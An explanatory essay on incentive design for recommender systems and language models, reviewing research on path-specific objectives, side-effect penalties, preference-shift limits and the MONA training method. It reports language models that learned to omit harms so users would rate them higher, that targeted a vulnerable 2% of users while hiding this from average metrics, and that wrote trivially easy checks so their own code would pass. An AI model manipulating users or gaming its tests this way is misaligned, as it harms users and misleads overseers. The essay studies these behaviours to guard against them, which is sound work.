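The experiment with late-night reminders on a Chinese video platform, described earlier, is field evidence that a brief intervention can change a real recommender's behaviour for weeks. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should judge interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system. But the recommender may simply have learned from new data, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommender changed people because doing so improved its objective.

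Experiments with language models come closer to showing this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is an instrumental control incentive, because the model's advice could raise the rating by changing what the user did.

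In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. Filtering the training data with a second language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers simulated the users and designed their weaknesses, and they concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic.

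El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write social media posts that simulated readers would prefer. The better-known result is that under one training method, disinformation from one model, Qwen, rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Under the same method, disinformation from the other model, Llama, fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although its posts also became slightly more popular. Competing for an audience can therefore increase disinformation, but it doesn't always. The models were rewarded for single posts, so the experiment didn't test whether they would learn to change readers over time.

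A chatbot can also change the questions people ask it. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which two models write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first answers are more impressive, so most of its users try something difficult next, while most of the old model's users stay with routine requests. Over two requests, the new model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the old one 86.7%. The old model would therefore win a live test scored on successful answers, although the new one does as well on routine requests and much better on difficult ones. A model could also raise its score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks. Li's argument is theoretical, and no field data yet show how often this happens.

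### How a path-specific objective works

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive from the objective itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate variable. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs.
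2. Choose the permitted paths. In the diagram used for scoring, delete the arrows through which the system's action reaches the delicate variable.
3. Choose a baseline action, and work out how the delicate variable would have developed under it. This is its natural distribution.
4. Score each possible action as if the delicate variable had followed that natural distribution.

For one decision, the score is

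P(a) = U(a, Z_b) − U(b, Z_b)

where a is the action under consideration, b is the baseline action, and Z_b is the value the delicate variable would take under b. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

If quarrels are the delicate variable and the baseline is a post that starts none, the heated post scores 1.0 and the calm post 1.2, so the system picks the calm one.

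The system can still respond to the delicate variable when something else changes it. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path, for a reward of 1, or by a short path, for a reward of 10. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, but the path-specific agent takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, the path-specific agent takes the short path. A feed with such an objective could likewise adapt to a quarrel that has already started, without gaining anything by starting one.

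### The third post

Suppose a third post earns 1.3 directly and starts the same quarrels as the heated one, and those quarrels do 0.5 of harm to the people who read them.

| Post | Ordinary objective (quarrels earn 0.5) | Path-specific objective (quarrels ignored) | Enlarged score (quarrels cost 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Calm | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

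With the path-specific objective, the system picks the third post, and the quarrels that follow are just as bad for the people reading the insults. The quarrels are now a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, because the system would choose the same post even if it started no quarrels.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which means that a system with no reason to change the delicate variable is unlikely to harm it much by accident. They found that this condition fails in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. There, they treated users' interests as delicate and used a path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy. Interests drifted less than under the ordinary score, with similar accuracy, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. But interests still drifted, because the simulated users always became more interested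 in what they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

Comment threads don't look stable either. Provocative posts draw more people into the comments, and people often reply to posts that conflict with their values. A ranking system could therefore cause many quarrels just by showing posts that do well on other kinds of reactions.

### Knowing the paths and choosing the baseline

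A ranking formula that leaves out comments can still reward posts for starting quarrels. If a quarrel brings readers back to a post, they may like or share it, and a model trained on those reactions will favour posts that start quarrels. To prevent this, the designer has to find every way a quarrel can increase the reward, including through other posts and later visits.

For a single view, a platform could estimate the direct part of a post's value by randomly collapsing the comments. Both the enlarged score and the path-specific objective would use this estimate, but only the enlarged score would add a value for the thread.

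Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects over several steps. A heated post changes the comments, the comments change who comes back, and those people change the next thread. Calculating the score requires knowing what the post would have earned later if it had kept its other effects but started no quarrels, and that combination can't be observed in a real feed. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate that value in a simulation, but a platform would need further assumptions about how people behave.

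The baseline also affects the ranking. Suppose the delicate variable is the reader's mood. A heated post scores 1.0 with a reader in an ordinary mood and 1.6 with an angry one, while a calm post scores 1.2 with either. If the baseline is a feed without quarrels, the calm post ranks higher. If it is the platform's current feed, which already makes people angry, the heated post ranks higher. The second baseline removes the reward for making people angrier, but the platform still benefits from anger it caused earlier.

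Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways to set the baseline:

| Baseline | What it assumes | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy | The delicate variable develops as it would under that policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| A rule for the variable | It follows its usual course | The designer knows how it tends to change |
| A fixed value | It stays as it was at the start | It would change little anyway |

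The first worked slightly better than the other two in the news simulation. None of the three may depend on the system's current choice, because that would restore the path the designer cut.

### Whether to count an effect or cut its path

The case for counting spillovers rests on three premises. A thread affects readers whether or not the system had a reason to cause it. The platform can measure a thread's value well enough to improve its choices. And the system can't raise the measured value much by manipulating people or the measure itself.

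The argument for cutting the path is that the effects matter but may be impossible to value safely. It depends on the designer being able to find the paths and defend the baseline, and on harm done without an incentive being small. The argument is stronger for more capable systems, because a better optimiser is more likely to find errors in a measure of thread quality.

The third premise of the argument for leaving an effect out of the objective looks weak for quarrels under a post, so leaving them out is not enough by itself. This approach seems better suited to effects on a reader's political opinions. Readers can say whether a discussion was worth their time, but a platform has no comparable way to decide which opinions they should hold.

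Cutting a path from the objective can also hide benefits. Li's example shows why a company might want to compare two chatbots on the same requests, which is much like a path-specific comparison that holds users' choices at a baseline. In that example, the comparison correctly shows that the new model is better. But suppose users of the old model have stopped asking for help with difficult emails because it did them badly. A comparison on the old model's requests would then include hardly any difficult emails and show almost no improvement, even though much of the new model's value would come from people learning to ask for more.

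Removing an incentive to cause harm doesn't create an incentive to help. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a related method for AI systems that a person may need to shut down. The method removes the system's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but gives it no incentive to tell the person what they need to know to decide well. Likewise, a ranker whose objective leaves out effects on comment threads would have no incentive to improve them.

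### Penalties for side effects

A third approach is to penalise the system for changing things at all. Relative reachability penalises an action if it makes some situations harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised because the room can't return to how it was. Attainable utility preservation instead gives the agent several extra goals and penalises any action that makes it more or less able to achieve them.

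Such a penalty could rule out the third post, which leads the calm one by only 0.1. But it could also rule out a post that starts an unusually good discussion, because that is a large change too. And if the baseline is the starting state, the system may gain by preventing changes that would have happened without it, such as two commenters settling their dispute.

Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about people's preferences. They distinguish between a system having no incentive to change preferences and having an incentive to keep them the same. They think having no incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

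### Combining a limit with a cut path

A platform could rank posts by their path-specific scores and exclude any post that exceeds a limit on harm. A limit of 0.2 per post would exclude the heated post and the third post, and the calm post would rank first. The platform wouldn't have to decide exactly how much a good thread is worth.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences. It measures the shift against what would have happened under a baseline policy, and caps both the shift at each step and the total. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, it suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. A cap allows some persuasion, but can't by itself distinguish good arguments from manipulative ones.

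The limit can also give the system a reason to influence the effects that were left out of its objective. If the system learns from measured harm, it can stay under the limit by starting fewer quarrels or by driving away the people who report them. Instead, a separate model that the ranker's results can't change could predict the harm in advance. This is the same idea as rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, and the limit would be only as good as the prediction.

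In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a similar separation on language models. Their method trains a model on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, but not on the later results themselves. In one test, a model had to write checks for a computer program and then write the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks so easy that almost any program would pass. With MONA, its measured scores were lower but its programs were better. The method still leaves the model an incentive to impress the overseer, and the tasks with language models had only two steps.

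For a feed, the overseer could be a panel that judges, before a post goes out, what kind of discussion it is likely to start. The panel's forecasts would improve if it could see how earlier threads turned out, but its approval would then depend partly on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from a concern in the original work that the protection may weaken as this dependence grows, until the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. A platform could let the panel learn only from posts shown at random. The ranker wouldn't have chosen those posts, but it would still have influenced the people commenting on them.
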